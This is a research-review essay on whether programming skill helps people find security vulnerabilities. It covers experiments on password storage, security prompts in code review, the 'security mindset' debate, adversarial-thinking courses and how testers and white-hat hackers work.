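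How much judgement it takes to check a tool's alerts depends on the tool. Elder and colleagues had two researchers check the alerts from one static tool, and only 4 of 698 were false, so a developer who accepted them all would have been right 99 per cent of the time. One of the dynamic tools raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false. Practice seems to speed up checking a great deal. With static tools, the researchers confirmed an estimated 18 to 32 vulnerabilities per hour, and the students about one. Some of that difference comes from the set-up, since the researchers went through hundreds of alerts, many of them alike, while student teams had to check only about ten from each tool.

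Programming experience appears to help once a tool has flagged the problem. Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) compared participants who saw notifications from one of two static analysis tools, SpotBugs or SonarQube, with a control group. Participants with more software development experience answered more accurately, as did those who thought the vulnerability was severe and those who were more confident. Even so, 67 per cent of the SpotBugs group, 86 per cent of the SonarQube group and 96 per cent of the control group got at least one question about correcting the code wrong. The result may differ from the Berkeley experiment's because a notification turns the task into one that programmers practise every day, which is understanding a particular piece of code and repairing it.

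Rating the severity of a flaw is further removed from finding one. The 73 participants in the experiment by Allodi and colleagues knew that each of their thirty vulnerabilities was real. A short text told them which product it was in, what caused it and usually what an attacker could do with it. They only had to choose from two to four answers on each of seven measures. Someone could do this well and still miss the same flaw when reading the program, because the description had already identified it for them. A reviewer who is good at spotting bad code may also not know whether a flaw exposes a whole system or one file.

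One item concerned the Windows program that edits fax cover pages. According to the description, remote attackers could use a specially made cover page to run their own code on a victim's computer. The attack is nevertheless officially rated as local, presumably because the file does its damage when the victim opens it on their own machine. It is also rated as simple, needing no special privileges and requiring some action by the victim. A randomly chosen student without security training got all four points wrong and was confident in the answers. The randomly chosen security student and professional each made one mistake.

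Security training helped on most of the measures. When choosing between two ratings for how complex an attack would be, untrained students were wrong 47 per cent of the time, and trained students and professionals 35 per cent. Professionals had a clear advantage only in judging whether the victim has to do something. They were wrong 28 per cent of the time, while both groups of students were wrong 45 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Years of dealing with real users may teach this better than a degree does. None of the professionals had specialised in security at university, but they did about as well as the trained students overall, which suggests that study and practice can lead to about the same level. Allodi and colleagues suggest that experts lose their advantage when a problem is new and none of their ready-made rules apply, and the rating scheme was new to everyone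 in the experiment.

Among the professionals, specific experience mattered more than the comparison between groups suggests. Each additional year in security multiplied the odds of a mistake by 0.86 when judging whether the victim has to act, and by 0.80 when judging what privileges the attacker needs. Professionals who rated their knowledge of attack techniques above novice level had about half the odds of error on how an attacker reaches the system (0.49) and on how complex the attack is (0.42). Neither years in security nor knowledge of attacks made a statistically significant difference on the three measures of damage. These estimates are shaky because only 13 of the 19 professionals filled in the background questionnaire, but they fit the idea that different kinds of practice improve different judgements.

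The experiment also supports the worry that reviewers share blind spots. Allodi and colleagues estimated how much the tendency to make mistakes varied between people and between vulnerabilities, after allowing for group, confidence and type of flaw. On five of the seven measures, it varied two to seven times as much between vulnerabilities as between people. If finding flaws works the same way, a team that adds reviewers will keep finding the same easy flaws. But some of the difficulty came from vague descriptions, which a reviewer who has the code would not have to rely on.

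### Checking code written with an AI assistant

Programmers who use AI assistants now spend more of their time judging code they did not write. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports interviews with 15 professional engineers and coding sessions in which they used such assistants on security-relevant tasks. The engineers used to think about security while writing code, but now seemed to leave it until they reviewed the result. If that is typical, the ability to spot flaws in existing code, which was useful mainly to reviewers, becomes the main safeguard for all programmers.

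Programmers may be poor at spotting security flaws in existing code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 44 professional developers completed security programming tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. The researchers told them that security would count. No participant produced a fully secure solution with or without Copilot, whatever their background, and many did not recognise that their code was still insecure. Developers who check their own work have the same gaps in knowledge as when they wrote it. That should be less of a problem with code from Copilot, but the experiment did not ask anyone to review another person's code, so it cannot show whether a second developer would have caught more.

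The engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* belonged to three cohorts: those who learned their trade before AI tools were common, those who adopted them mid-career, and those who have used them throughout their careers. Cohort did not reliably predict how securely an engineer worked in the sessions. With about five people in each cohort, only a very large difference would have shown up.

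## Missing skill or missing attention

A programmer who leaves a vulnerability in her code may not know how to avoid it. She may know how but not think of it, because she is busy getting a web page to work. Or she may think of it and decide not to bother, since her client is paying for a working page and will never look at how the database stores passwords.

These explanations have different consequences for transfer. If programmers do not know how to write safe code, years of programming have not taught them. If they know how but do not think to do it, they have a skill that many experiments would miss, and it might appear as soon as somebody hired them to look for flaws.

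Researchers can test whether participants lack skill or attention by telling only some of them to attend to security. Those who lack the knowledge should then try and fail, or produce something that only looks safe. Those who lack only attention should mostly succeed. But people who saw no reason to bother should also do better, because an instruction from a client gives them a reason. To distinguish low motivation from inattention, researchers therefore also have to vary the pay or the stakes, or find out what participants were thinking.

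It helps to split the chance that someone writes secure code into two factors:

P(secure) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that she tries).

Attention and motivation mostly affect the first factor, and knowledge mostly affects the second.

### Storing passwords

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn have run a series of experiments comparing prompted and unprompted developers. The developers write the part of a website that registers new users and saves their passwords. A safe site stores only salted hashes made with a slow hash function, so that someone who steals the database can test only a few guesses per second.

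*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) describes the first experiment, with 20 computer science students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended it to 40. Each student had eight hours in a laboratory and received 100 euros. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java programming interfaces.

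None of the 20 unprompted students stored the passwords securely. Two tried and gave up. Of the 20 prompted students, 14 tried and 12 achieved at least some security, all by copying and pasting code.

Of the 28 students who handed in insecure code, 15 said they would have written it securely for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers, who had been programming for eight years on average, to finish the registration code for a sports photo-sharing site. They offered either 100 or 200 euros, asked about half of the freelancers to store the passwords securely, and revealed that it was a study only after receiving the code.

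Thirteen of the 21 prompted freelancers stored the passwords securely in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 unprompted ones (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). These counts exclude one freelancer who guessed that the job was a study. Unprompted freelancers did slightly better than unprompted students, but the difference could be chance, so the students' excuse mostly does not hold up. In *Replication* (2020), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues hired freelancers who knew they were in a study and got nearly the same result.

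| Participants | Secure when prompted | Secure when unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

The series also includes developers employed by companies, who knew that the task was for research. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that these developers chose safer methods than students or freelancers did, but that the security of their work also varied when nobody prompted them. Working as a company developer may therefore raise the general level of security without removing the need to ask for it.

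These counts rest on a lenient standard. The freelancer experiment counted any hash as secure, even unsalted MD5, a fast and outdated function. In the individual submissions, 14 of the 21 unprompted freelancers saved the passwords as plain text, and only seven tried to protect them. Of the 21 prompted freelancers, three saved plain text despite the instruction, and 18 tried to protect the passwords. Prompting raised the share who tried from a third to six in seven.

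Prompting did much less to improve the quality of what they tried. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7, and every solution that scored 5 or more used bcrypt or PBKDF2, which are designed to be slow. Among the freelancers who tried, two of the seven unprompted (29 per cent) and six of the 18 prompted (33 per cent) scored at least 5. With so few people the true rates could be quite different, but the figures fit the idea that a prompt makes people try without changing what they know.

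Many of the others used methods that only looked safe. Some used Base64, which anyone can reverse because it only rewrites data in a different set of characters. Others encrypted the passwords with a key, so anyone who obtains the key can read them all, and almost all of these freelancers built the key from the website's name. One freelancer said that MD5 made passwords "almost impossible to compromise". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) likewise reports that developers who store passwords insecurely believe they are following best practice.

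When freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers pointed this out and asked for secure storage. They did this with 18 people, including the one who suspected a study. Six of them switched to Base64 or encryption. The other twelve hashed the passwords, but eight of those used a fast function without a salt. Only the remaining four had known how to store passwords securely all along and had not done it. One of them, who later told the researchers that he always wrote the best code, added bcrypt in four minutes.

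### Whether anyone had a reason to bother

Some freelancers had clearly thought about security and left it out anyway, so forgetfulness cannot explain their insecure submissions. One asked whether he should store the passwords securely, then submitted code that stored them in plain text before the researchers could answer. Another, who had been explicitly told to store them securely, used Base64 although he knew it was the wrong technique.

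Freelancers also seem to treat security as additional work that should cost more. When the job description asked for secure storage, 11 of the 31 people offered 100 euros accepted, compared with 14 of the 20 offered 200 euros (p = 0.02). When the description did not mention security, 12 of 18 accepted the lower offer and 11 of 14 the higher one, a difference that could be due to chance. One freelancer asked for another 20 euros when the researchers requested secure storage.

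Higher pay did not clearly produce safer code, however. Eleven of the 22 freelancers paid 200 euros submitted a secure solution the first time, compared with 6 of the 20 paid 100 euros (p = 0.22). The difference is in the direction expected if higher pay helped, and Naiakshina and colleagues advise against dismissing it, given the small sample. But the gap between prompted and unprompted freelancers was much larger, and adding a sentence to a job description costs much less than doubling the fee.

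Developers' reports of their own motives are of limited help here. Thirty freelancers said they would store passwords securely without being asked, but 14 of them had made an insecure first submission. The experiment also detected no effect of years of Java experience (p = 0.21) or of having stored passwords before (p = 0.52), although with about ten people in each condition it could have detected only large effects.

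### Reviewers who receive a warning

Prompting also affects how people read code. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, by Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, freelancers reviewed insecure password-storage code instead of writing their own, and prompting had a similar effect. Larissa Braz and colleagues at the University of Zurich have studied the question with other vulnerabilities and more people.

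For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Most participants were developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The instructions did not mention security. Each participant saw one of two vulnerabilities, chosen at random. One was an SQL injection, where the program pasted an employee's ID into a query. The other was in a function that let employees buy extra holiday. It multiplied the number of days by a price that depended on seniority without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who bought minus five days would receive money.

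After the review, the researchers warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without describing it, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Vulnerability | Found in the first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number of days (66 reviewers) | 14 | 7 | 45 |

The warning helped 13 of the 28 reviewers (46 per cent) who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 (13 per cent) who had missed the negative number. Lack of attention could therefore explain almost half of the failures on the SQL injection, a standard textbook flaw, but few of the failures on the negative number, which reviewers had to work out for themselves.

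Sixty people did not find their vulnerability even after the warning, but this does not show that all of them lacked the skill. Of the reviewers who never saw the negative number, some said they had not paid attention or had been looking at other aspects of the code. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug in the same code, and eight mentioned mistaking it for the vulnerability. The only reward for taking part was a five-dollar donation to charity, so some may not have tried hard the second time.

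The effect of the warning is also uncertain, because no comparison group did both reviews without it. Some of the 20 successes may be due to the second look itself or to the security questionnaire between the two reviews. Three of the mentions came from people who said they had noticed the SQL injection in the first review but had not been confident enough to report it.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They randomly assigned 150 participants to review 160 lines of user-registration code, either with no special instruction or with an instruction to focus on security. Two other groups received the same security instruction and a checklist. The code had two vulnerabilities. It used MD5 to hash passwords, and when a database query failed, it wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted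 password.

Without the instruction, 1 of 33 reviewers (3 per cent) found the log flaw and 7 of 33 (21 per cent) found the use of MD5. With it, 19 of 41 (46 per cent) found the log flaw and 25 of 41 (61 per cent) found the use of MD5. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish, which could have made the randomly assigned groups less alike, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

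According to the paper's summary, the instruction made detection eight times as probable, but eight is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, reviewers in the three groups given an instruction found 54 per cent of what they could have found, compared with 12 per cent for reviewers given none. Detection was therefore about four and a half times as probable with an instruction, which is still a very large effect for a single sentence.

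Checklists added no detectable benefit, even one with only seven items, all relevant to the code under review. If reviewers mainly needed to know where to look, a checklist should have helped a lot. Braz and colleagues suggest that some participants hardly used the checklist, and a few said they had ignored it or read it after the review. A checklist item about whether the hash function is strong is also little help to a reviewer who believes MD5 is strong.

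Reviewers who missed the log flaw without an instruction mostly said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code, while those who missed MD5 mostly said they did not know enough, with or without the instruction. So the instruction helped less with MD5, where it roughly tripled the detection rate, than with the log flaw, where it raised the rate from 3 to 46 per cent. The one person who found the log flaw without the instruction worked at a bank that emails its staff about sensitive data in logs.

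Years of professional development made no detectable difference to whether participants found either flaw. Participants who said they think about vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find the log flaw, and the same habit was associated with success in the 2021 experiment. People with this habit may know more about security, so these results do not show that the habit itself helps.

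Someone who searches for vulnerabilities on purpose is always prompted, so the results for unprompted reviewers underestimate how well developers would do at it. The prompted results are more relevant. Even when reviewers knew to look for security problems, about half of them missed each flaw in 160 lines of code, and real searches cover far more code.

### Mistakes made by people who were trying

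If lack of attention were the main problem, people who had security in mind and a reason to care about it would make few errors, and most of those would be slips. *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) examined 94 programs from a contest in which teams built software to a specification and then attacked each other's programs. Teams submitted 866 exploits against those 94 programs. They had some background in security, knew that others would attack their code, and lost points for vulnerabilities.

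The researchers spent six months classifying the vulnerabilities by hand. They found simple mistakes, where a team had the right idea but made an error in carrying it out, in 21 per cent of the programs, and vulnerabilities caused by a misunderstanding of security concepts in 78 per cent. A program with both kinds counts in both figures. The researchers had to infer what a team had understood from what it had built, so they may have misclassified some vulnerabilities. But the difference is large, and it points towards missing knowledge rather than missing attention.

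The Gemini and Copilot experiments are consistent with this. Developers in both left vulnerabilities in their code even though the researchers had told them security mattered.

The password experiments appear to support the attention explanation more than the contest does, partly because their task is easier. A developer who remembers to protect passwords can find a working example online within minutes. The contest teams had to design their own protection for a whole program, and many made mistakes that a reminder would not have prevented. Lack of attention is probably the more common cause of failure when a standard solution exists, and lack of knowledge when the programmer has to work out what could go wrong.

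### Asking an AI assistant for code

An AI assistant could in principle make attention matter more and knowledge matter less, because a developer who remembers to ask for secure code does not need to know how to write it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, 14 engineers chose one or more of three coding tasks to do with Google's Gemini assistant: writing a function that updates a user's profile, setting up a new project, or repairing a file-upload function that mixed up different users' files. None of the tasks mentioned security. According to most of the paper, none of the engineers mentioned it in their first request to the assistant either, though one passage says that 12 of the 14 did not.

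The participants had just finished an interview about security, and several had described the dangers of AI-written code in some detail. Talking about security in general therefore seems to do much less than an instruction attached to the task, although with 14 people and no comparison group the experiment cannot measure how much less. The participants also may not have cared much about a practice task. One engineer said he was satisfied with the result for a study but would not have been in his job.

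Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One, who had about two years' experience, noticed that the assistant's code read the user's ID from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit another person's profile by changing the ID. After finishing the task, the other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant mentioned attacks that overload a server, which he had not thought of.

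The paper argues from these cases that specific security knowledge and the habit of checking matter more than years of experience. That may be true, and it fits what Braz and colleagues found among reviewers, but two people are weak evidence. The participants also had between one and five years' experience, a range too narrow to show much effect of experience. The second engineer's approach is probably the most useful finding, since anyone can copy it without knowing much about security. But it depends on the assistant raising the right concerns and the developer being able to tell whether the answers are right.

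### Whether tools and employers are to blame

Some researchers blame security mistakes on the design of programming tools rather than on what developers know or remember. Green and Smith argued in *Developers are Not the Enemy* (2016) for programming interfaces that ordinary developers can use safely. Naiakshina and colleagues cite a review of reported cryptographic vulnerabilities, which found that 83 per cent came from developers misusing a library. If most developers who use a library misuse it, the library is probably badly designed.

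The password experiments offer good evidence for this view. Half of the students used Spring, a framework with a ready-made component for storing passwords, and the other half used JSF, in which they had to do the salting and hashing themselves. Among those who achieved some security, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while JSF users' scores ranged from 2 to 6. The component seems to have supplied the knowledge the students lacked, but developers had to choose to use it. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* found no framework at the time that stored passwords safely by default.

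Warnings inside the tools can also help. In an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 GitHub users, 73 per cent of those who received a security warning and advice from the programming interface improved their insecure code. *From Preventive to Reactive* proposes that AI assistants check their own code for vulnerabilities, or ask about security requirements before writing sensitive code. It cites an experiment in which security prompts and guidelines made developers less likely to use insecure suggestions from ChatGPT.

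Employers and clients contribute to this too. Naiakshina and colleagues write that those without a technical background ask for software that works and rarely ask for security. Most of the freelancers who talked about responsibility thought the client should have put security in the task description. In the 2026 interviews, one engineer complained that executives were pushing AI tools without understanding the vulnerabilities that come with them.

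There are reasonable replies to this. Good tools didn't help students who never thought to use them. None of the unprompted students stored passwords securely, with or without Spring. Finifter and Wagner's earlier analysis of nine web applications found that developers almost never used their frameworks' password-storage support. Freelancers could choose their own methods, and those who chose Base64 could have used bcrypt. Company developers also varied when nobody prompted them, so a steady job alone does not solve the problem.

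Advocates of better tools can answer most of this by proposing to make protection the default, so that developers get it without thinking. For passwords and SQL queries, that answer seems essentially right to me and well supported by the evidence.

Relying on a library works less well for the holiday program, because no library can determine that an employee should not be able to buy minus five days. A person has to think of that, and 45 of the 66 reviewers who saw the code never did, even after a warning.

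Missing attention is easier for employers to remedy than missing skill, because they can ask for security in one sentence. Across the three password experiments with counts, 40 of 63 participants who were prompted stored passwords securely, compared with 9 of 62 who were not. A client who doesn't ask for secure storage therefore deserves much of the blame when it is missing. It is harder to blame the client for the failures of the 23 participants who were asked for secure storage and did not deliver it. Most of the prompted freelancers who failed had tried to store passwords securely but used methods that do not work.

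## The security mindset

Most reviewers of the holiday program missed its flaw even after a warning, although they only had to consider that someone might enter a negative number. Practitioners call this kind of thinking the security mindset, and some of them think it is harder to acquire than technical knowledge. If programming does not teach it, a very good programmer could still be a poor hacker.

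### Two questions about one program

A developer who tests a program asks whether it does the right thing on the inputs she expects. An attacker asks whether any input at all makes it do something its owner meant to forbid. Write E for the set of expected inputs and I for the set of all possible inputs, which includes E. The developer, the attacker and the defender each hope that a different claim is true:

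- Developer: for every x in E, the program does the right thing.
- Attacker: for at least one x in I, the program does something forbidden.
- Defender: for every x in I, the program does nothing forbidden.

The developer's claim and the attacker's can both be true. The login function that pastes a visitor's name into a query works for every ordinary name and password, but it also lets in a visitor who types `alice' --`, because that name lies outside E. Testing ordinary names would not reveal this, no matter how many the developer tried.

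An attacker can prove a program vulnerable with a single input, but a defender who wants to prove it safe must account for every possible input. She can't test them all, because an English keyboard can produce more than 10³⁹ different names of twenty characters. She needs an argument that covers every input at once, and sending the name separately from the query gives her one.

She also has to do this everywhere. Suppose a site has 300 queries, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being written safely. The chance that all 300 are safe is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the chance for each query rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all are safe is still only 74 per cent.

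This makes the attacker's job sound easier than it is, because he has to find a flaw before he can use it. If one of 300 queries is unsafe and he has time to try 30, he has a one in ten chance of finding it. He may also need to exploit several flaws in sequence, as on the site that compares passwords in its own code. The defender has the source code and can check every query.

### Schneier's essay and its critics

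The essay usually cited for this idea is *The Security Mindset* (2008) by Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer. Schneier recalls opening an ant farm with a friend. The toy came without ants, and the buyer had to mail in a card with an address to receive them. The friend was surprised that a company would send ants by mail. Schneier was more interested that it would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. When he read about SmartWater, a liquid people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

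The friend considered the expected input, the buyer's own address, while Schneier looked for a different one. In a reply, Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, Ed Felten noted that many people would see no harm in sending a stranger some ants. But a failure that looks harmless can still reveal a missing check, and this company apparently had no way of knowing who had asked for the ants.

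Schneier writes that good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how to make them fail. He says that thinking about failure is not natural for engineers, and that the mindset is much harder to teach than cryptography or software security. But he also says that anyone can exercise it by trying to look at the world as an attacker would. These claims can both be true if the hard part is doing it habitually and unprompted.

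Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time, and one cited the engineer Henry Petroski, who wrote *To Engineer Is Human*. The best answer came from Pat Cahalan, who wrote that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as those caused by a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals study failures that somebody causes on purpose.

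Probability makes the difference clearer. An engineer can weigh each failure by how often it will happen:

expected failures = Σ p(x) · F(x),

where p(x) is the chance that input x occurs in ordinary use and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it does not. An attacker ignores p(x) and looks for any x with F(x) = 1. Hardly any honest employee would ask to buy minus five days of holiday, so the sum is close to zero and the program looks reliable. A dishonest employee can choose that input every time.

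### What the interviews can show

Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, took the first step from anecdote to data by interviewing 21 cybersecurity professionals. All of them strongly identified with a minimal description of the security mindset drawn from earlier literature. From the interviews, the researchers identified three connected aspects of the mindset. People who have it monitor their surroundings for things that look wrong, investigate whether these anomalies hide a security flaw, and evaluate how much the flaw matters in a wider context.

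In the ant farm example, Schneier noticed the odd card, worked out that he could send ants to anyone, and could then have asked whether stopping him was worth the trouble. In his essay, he counts only the noticing as the security mindset. One student he describes noticed that a car dealership returned her car after she gave only a surname, and wrote about how a thief might use this. Schneier considers the questions that follow, such as whether the dealer's insurance would cover a theft, to be domain expertise.

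Schoenmakers and colleagues report that the three aspects develop in different ways. If so, people don't acquire the mindset through any single process, and a course that improved one aspect might not improve the others.

The interviewees mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also said it put pressure on their mental health, caused tension at work and damaged personal relationships. Schneier's readers joked about similar trouble in 2008. One asked whether he could use Schneier as a reference when his wife looked at him strangely, and another complained that people respond to his analysis by saying only a criminal would think like that. Earlier literature on the mindset had not mentioned these problems, so the interviewees were at least not repeating the description the researchers had given them. Interviews with 21 people cannot show how common the problems are.

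The interviews also cannot show whether the mindset helps anyone find vulnerabilities. Suppose 80 per cent of excellent vulnerability finders would say they have it. The mindset might matter a great deal if only 20 per cent of mediocre finders would say the same, but it probably would not matter if 80 per cent of them would. Schoenmakers and colleagues spoke only to people who already claimed the mindset, so they could not estimate either figure. People who are good at a job may also credit their success to a trait they are proud of.

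### Whether the mindset explains anything

Explaining hacking skill by the security mindset risks circularity. If finding flaws is the only evidence that someone has the mindset, the mindset can't explain why they find flaws. Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, make this criticism of definitions of adversarial thinking, educators' term for much the same idea. Many definitions amount to "thinking like a hacker", and a hacker may be simply a person who thinks adversarially.

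To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need a measure of the security mindset that does not depend on knowing attacks. A reviewer who spots user input pasted into an SQL query may just remember a lecture on injection. Researchers could ask people how to abuse a car dealership or a postal offer, quiz them separately on known attacks, and then see who finds flaws in code. If, among people with equal quiz scores, those with more ideas for abuse found more flaws, the mindset would help explain who finds them. None of the studies described here does this. Braz and colleagues came closest when they asked reviewers whether they think about vulnerabilities while coding, but the answers may partly reflect knowledge of attacks.

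Young and Krishnamurthi studied beginners in an accelerated introductory programming course at Brown University in 2020. Most had little or no security education. The students also read articles and wrote short answers about computing and society. The researchers sampled 163 answers to seven of these assignments, from 105 students, and checked each for signs of a security mindset, such as taking another person's viewpoint or finding an unintended use of a system.

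They found that sign in 114 of the 163 answers. In one assignment, students had to look for hidden ways to abuse the course's discussion forum, and 23 of the 24 sampled answers showed it. One student noticed that the forum puts a yellow star beside the names of staff, so anyone could pass for staff by adding a star emoji to their surname. This is the same trick as registering a web address that looks like a bank's, and the student thought of it without any training in fraud.

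Young and Krishnamurthi conclude that students can think adversarially about systems far too complex for them to build. That counts against the view that the mindset is a rare gift. But the students learned from the questions what to look for, and the two graders worked on the course and might have wanted it to succeed. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the students' performance came from the course.

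The students did less when no one asked. In an assignment about the assumptions built into popular websites, they could have created an account as a different kind of person and watched what happened, but none of the 20 sampled groups ran an experiment that earned credit. Similarly, code reviewers found far more flaws when told to focus on security. Many people seem able to think about misuse for an hour when asked. If so, the mindset mainly affects whether a person tries, in the formula for secure code.

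Knowledge still affects what people find. The Brown students mostly wrote about social problems, which they knew from years of using such sites, and made few technical observations. In the forum assignment, none of the 24 answers speculated about how the software worked internally. People need to be familiar with forums to think of the star trick and with databases to think of an SQL injection. The mindset may be impossible to measure entirely apart from knowledge, because people can only imagine misusing things they understand to some extent.

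It is unclear whether people who have the security mindset in one field also have it in others. Schneier thinks they do, and says security professionals cannot enter a shop without noticing how they might shoplift. One of his critics replied that police officers, accountants and intelligence analysts also think about failure in their own domains, and probably carry the habit elsewhere. Nobody in that exchange offered evidence. Chess and memory training have failed to improve other abilities, which is a reason for doubt. At Brown, only 6 of the 163 sampled answers referred to an earlier assignment, even though the assignments had a lot in common. Young and Krishnamurthi caution that the students had to write briefly and may have used earlier ideas without saying so. They also noticed that many more students tried unusual characters when testing how websites handle names than when trying to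 fool a plagiarism detector about a week earlier. Something may have carried over, though the readings, a class discussion and the graders' comments could all have contributed.

### Teaching people to anticipate an attacker

Seth Hamman has done the most to turn the security mindset into something a teacher can grade. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) borrowed the psychologist Robert Sternberg's division of intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. They define adversarial thinking as the ability to adopt a hacker's technological capability, unconventional perspective and strategic reasoning.

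Their best example comes from Clifford Stoll's 1988 account of an intruder in Unix computers. A text editor called Gnu-Emacs had a mail feature that moved files into other users' directories. The intruder saw that it could also move a file into the system's own directory, where a scheduling program would run it and give him full control. Nobody had a legitimate reason to send mail there, so the developers had probably never considered it. The intruder needed to know Unix well, think of the odd destination, and alter the logs afterwards to hide what he had done.

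This definition seems right as a description of skilled hackers, but one of its parts, technological capability, is technical knowledge and not a mindset. A test based on the whole definition could not show whether the way of thinking adds anything to that knowledge.

Hamman's experiments concern only strategic reasoning. In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (2017), Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues gave students two hours of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Afterwards the students were significantly better at anticipating others' strategic actions.

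Frank Katz of Georgia Southern University taught a longer version, lasting six and a quarter hours, to a class of 21 in 2019. The slides of Katz, in *Adversarial Thinking*, show what the module's test measures. A company's database grows from Monday to Friday and moves to a safer server each weekend, so a thief who waits gets more data. The student has 100 hours a week for auditing the daily logs and must divide them among the five days. Each hour spent on a day's log adds one percentage point to the chance of catching a theft on that day. The score is

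Σ aᵢ [10dᵢ − vᵢ(1 − dᵢ)],

where dᵢ is the share of hours given to day i, vᵢ is the value of the data that day (from 1 on Monday to 5 on Friday), and aᵢ is the share of attackers who chose the day. Hamman's team had obtained those shares by asking 33 computer science undergraduates to play the thief. None attacked on Monday or Friday, 36 per cent chose Tuesday, 46 per cent Wednesday and 18 per cent Thursday.

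Scores rose for 16 of 19 students (p = 0.0012). Katz reports no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from repeating the exercise. An hour on Wednesday's log always earns more than an hour on any other day's, so a student gets the highest possible score by spending all 100 hours on Wednesday and leaving the other four days unguarded. A thief who learned of that plan would steal the data on another day. The test rewards guessing what 33 students did, which is a useful skill, but a defender also has to consider what an attacker could do.

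The exercise also differs from what Schneier described. A student can do well at it without noticing the danger herself, because the scenario states where it lies. Hamman's later teaching slides use the phrase "hacker mindset" for unconventional perspectives, the creative part of adversarial thinking, and not for strategic reasoning. The experiments therefore offer some evidence that teachers can improve strategic reasoning, the part of adversarial thinking that looks least like the security mindset.

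### Taught or innate

The computer scientist Fred Schneider asked in an editorial whether adversarial thinking can be taught or is an innate skill that only some people can develop. He wrote that the answer "is neither known nor aggressively being sought" (quoted in Hamman and Hopkinson). Bruce Schneier leaned towards thinking it is innate but called this speculation. He was following with interest a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and their own dormitories.

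Colin Percival, another security specialist, disagreed with Schneier in *Security is Mathematics*, arguing that the mindset is not peculiar to security people and that universities have trained students in it for centuries. A single counterexample is enough to refute a proof, just as it is enough to refute a defender's claim that a system is secure. Cahalan doubted that mathematical training was enough, because mathematical systems, unlike real ones, are usually closed. A mathematician may check every case that the rules allow and never consider that an attacker might ignore the rules.

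There is a similar dispute over whether schools can teach critical thinking as a general skill, apart from any subject, a question Willingham addresses in *How to teach critical thinking*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students* that a course built around a few useful and fairly easy reasoning strategies had effects that lasted long after it ended. If general habits of reasoning can last, a habit of asking how something could be misused might too, though Bishop's students were not looking for security flaws.

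Teaching can work even when people differ in innate ability, just as running coaches improve both slow and fast runners. In *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"* (2008), Adam Shostack wrote that security analysis is a teachable skill and that the best analysts have both talent and practice. But he wanted to stop telling people who are not security experts to "think like an attacker". The code-review experiments suggest that even vague advice can help, but someone who has never seen an attack has little idea how an attacker thinks.

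## How professional vulnerability finders work and learn

People who find vulnerabilities for a living have seen many attacks, and their work shows which parts of hacking a programmer already knows how to do. Researchers have interviewed, watched and timed them, but none gave the same tasks to ordinary programmers. The studies are therefore good evidence about what the job involves but only indirect evidence about whether programming skill transfers to hacking.

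### Testers and hackers

Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Hackers vs. Testers*, interviewed 25 people who look for vulnerabilities. Some were software testers, who check a company's program before release. The rest were white-hat hackers, who look for flaws in released programs and tell the owners about them, often for a payment known as a bug bounty. Both groups followed much the same steps:

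1. They gather information about the program, such as its language, its libraries and any vulnerabilities that people have already found in it.
2. They learn how it works by using it and reading its documentation and, where possible, its code.
3. They work out its attack surface, meaning all the places where an outsider can feed something in.
4. They explore, by trying inputs at those places or reading the code that handles them.
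5. They recognise that some odd behaviour they have found is a vulnerability.
6. They report it to the people who can fix it.

On a website with a login page, a vulnerability finder might register an account, click through every menu, list the forms that accept text, and type a single quote into each one. If the password-reset form returns a database error, she still has to recognise it as a sign that the form may be vulnerable to SQL injection. A developer taking over a colleague's project would also register an account and click through the menus, but few would list every place where a stranger can enter text.

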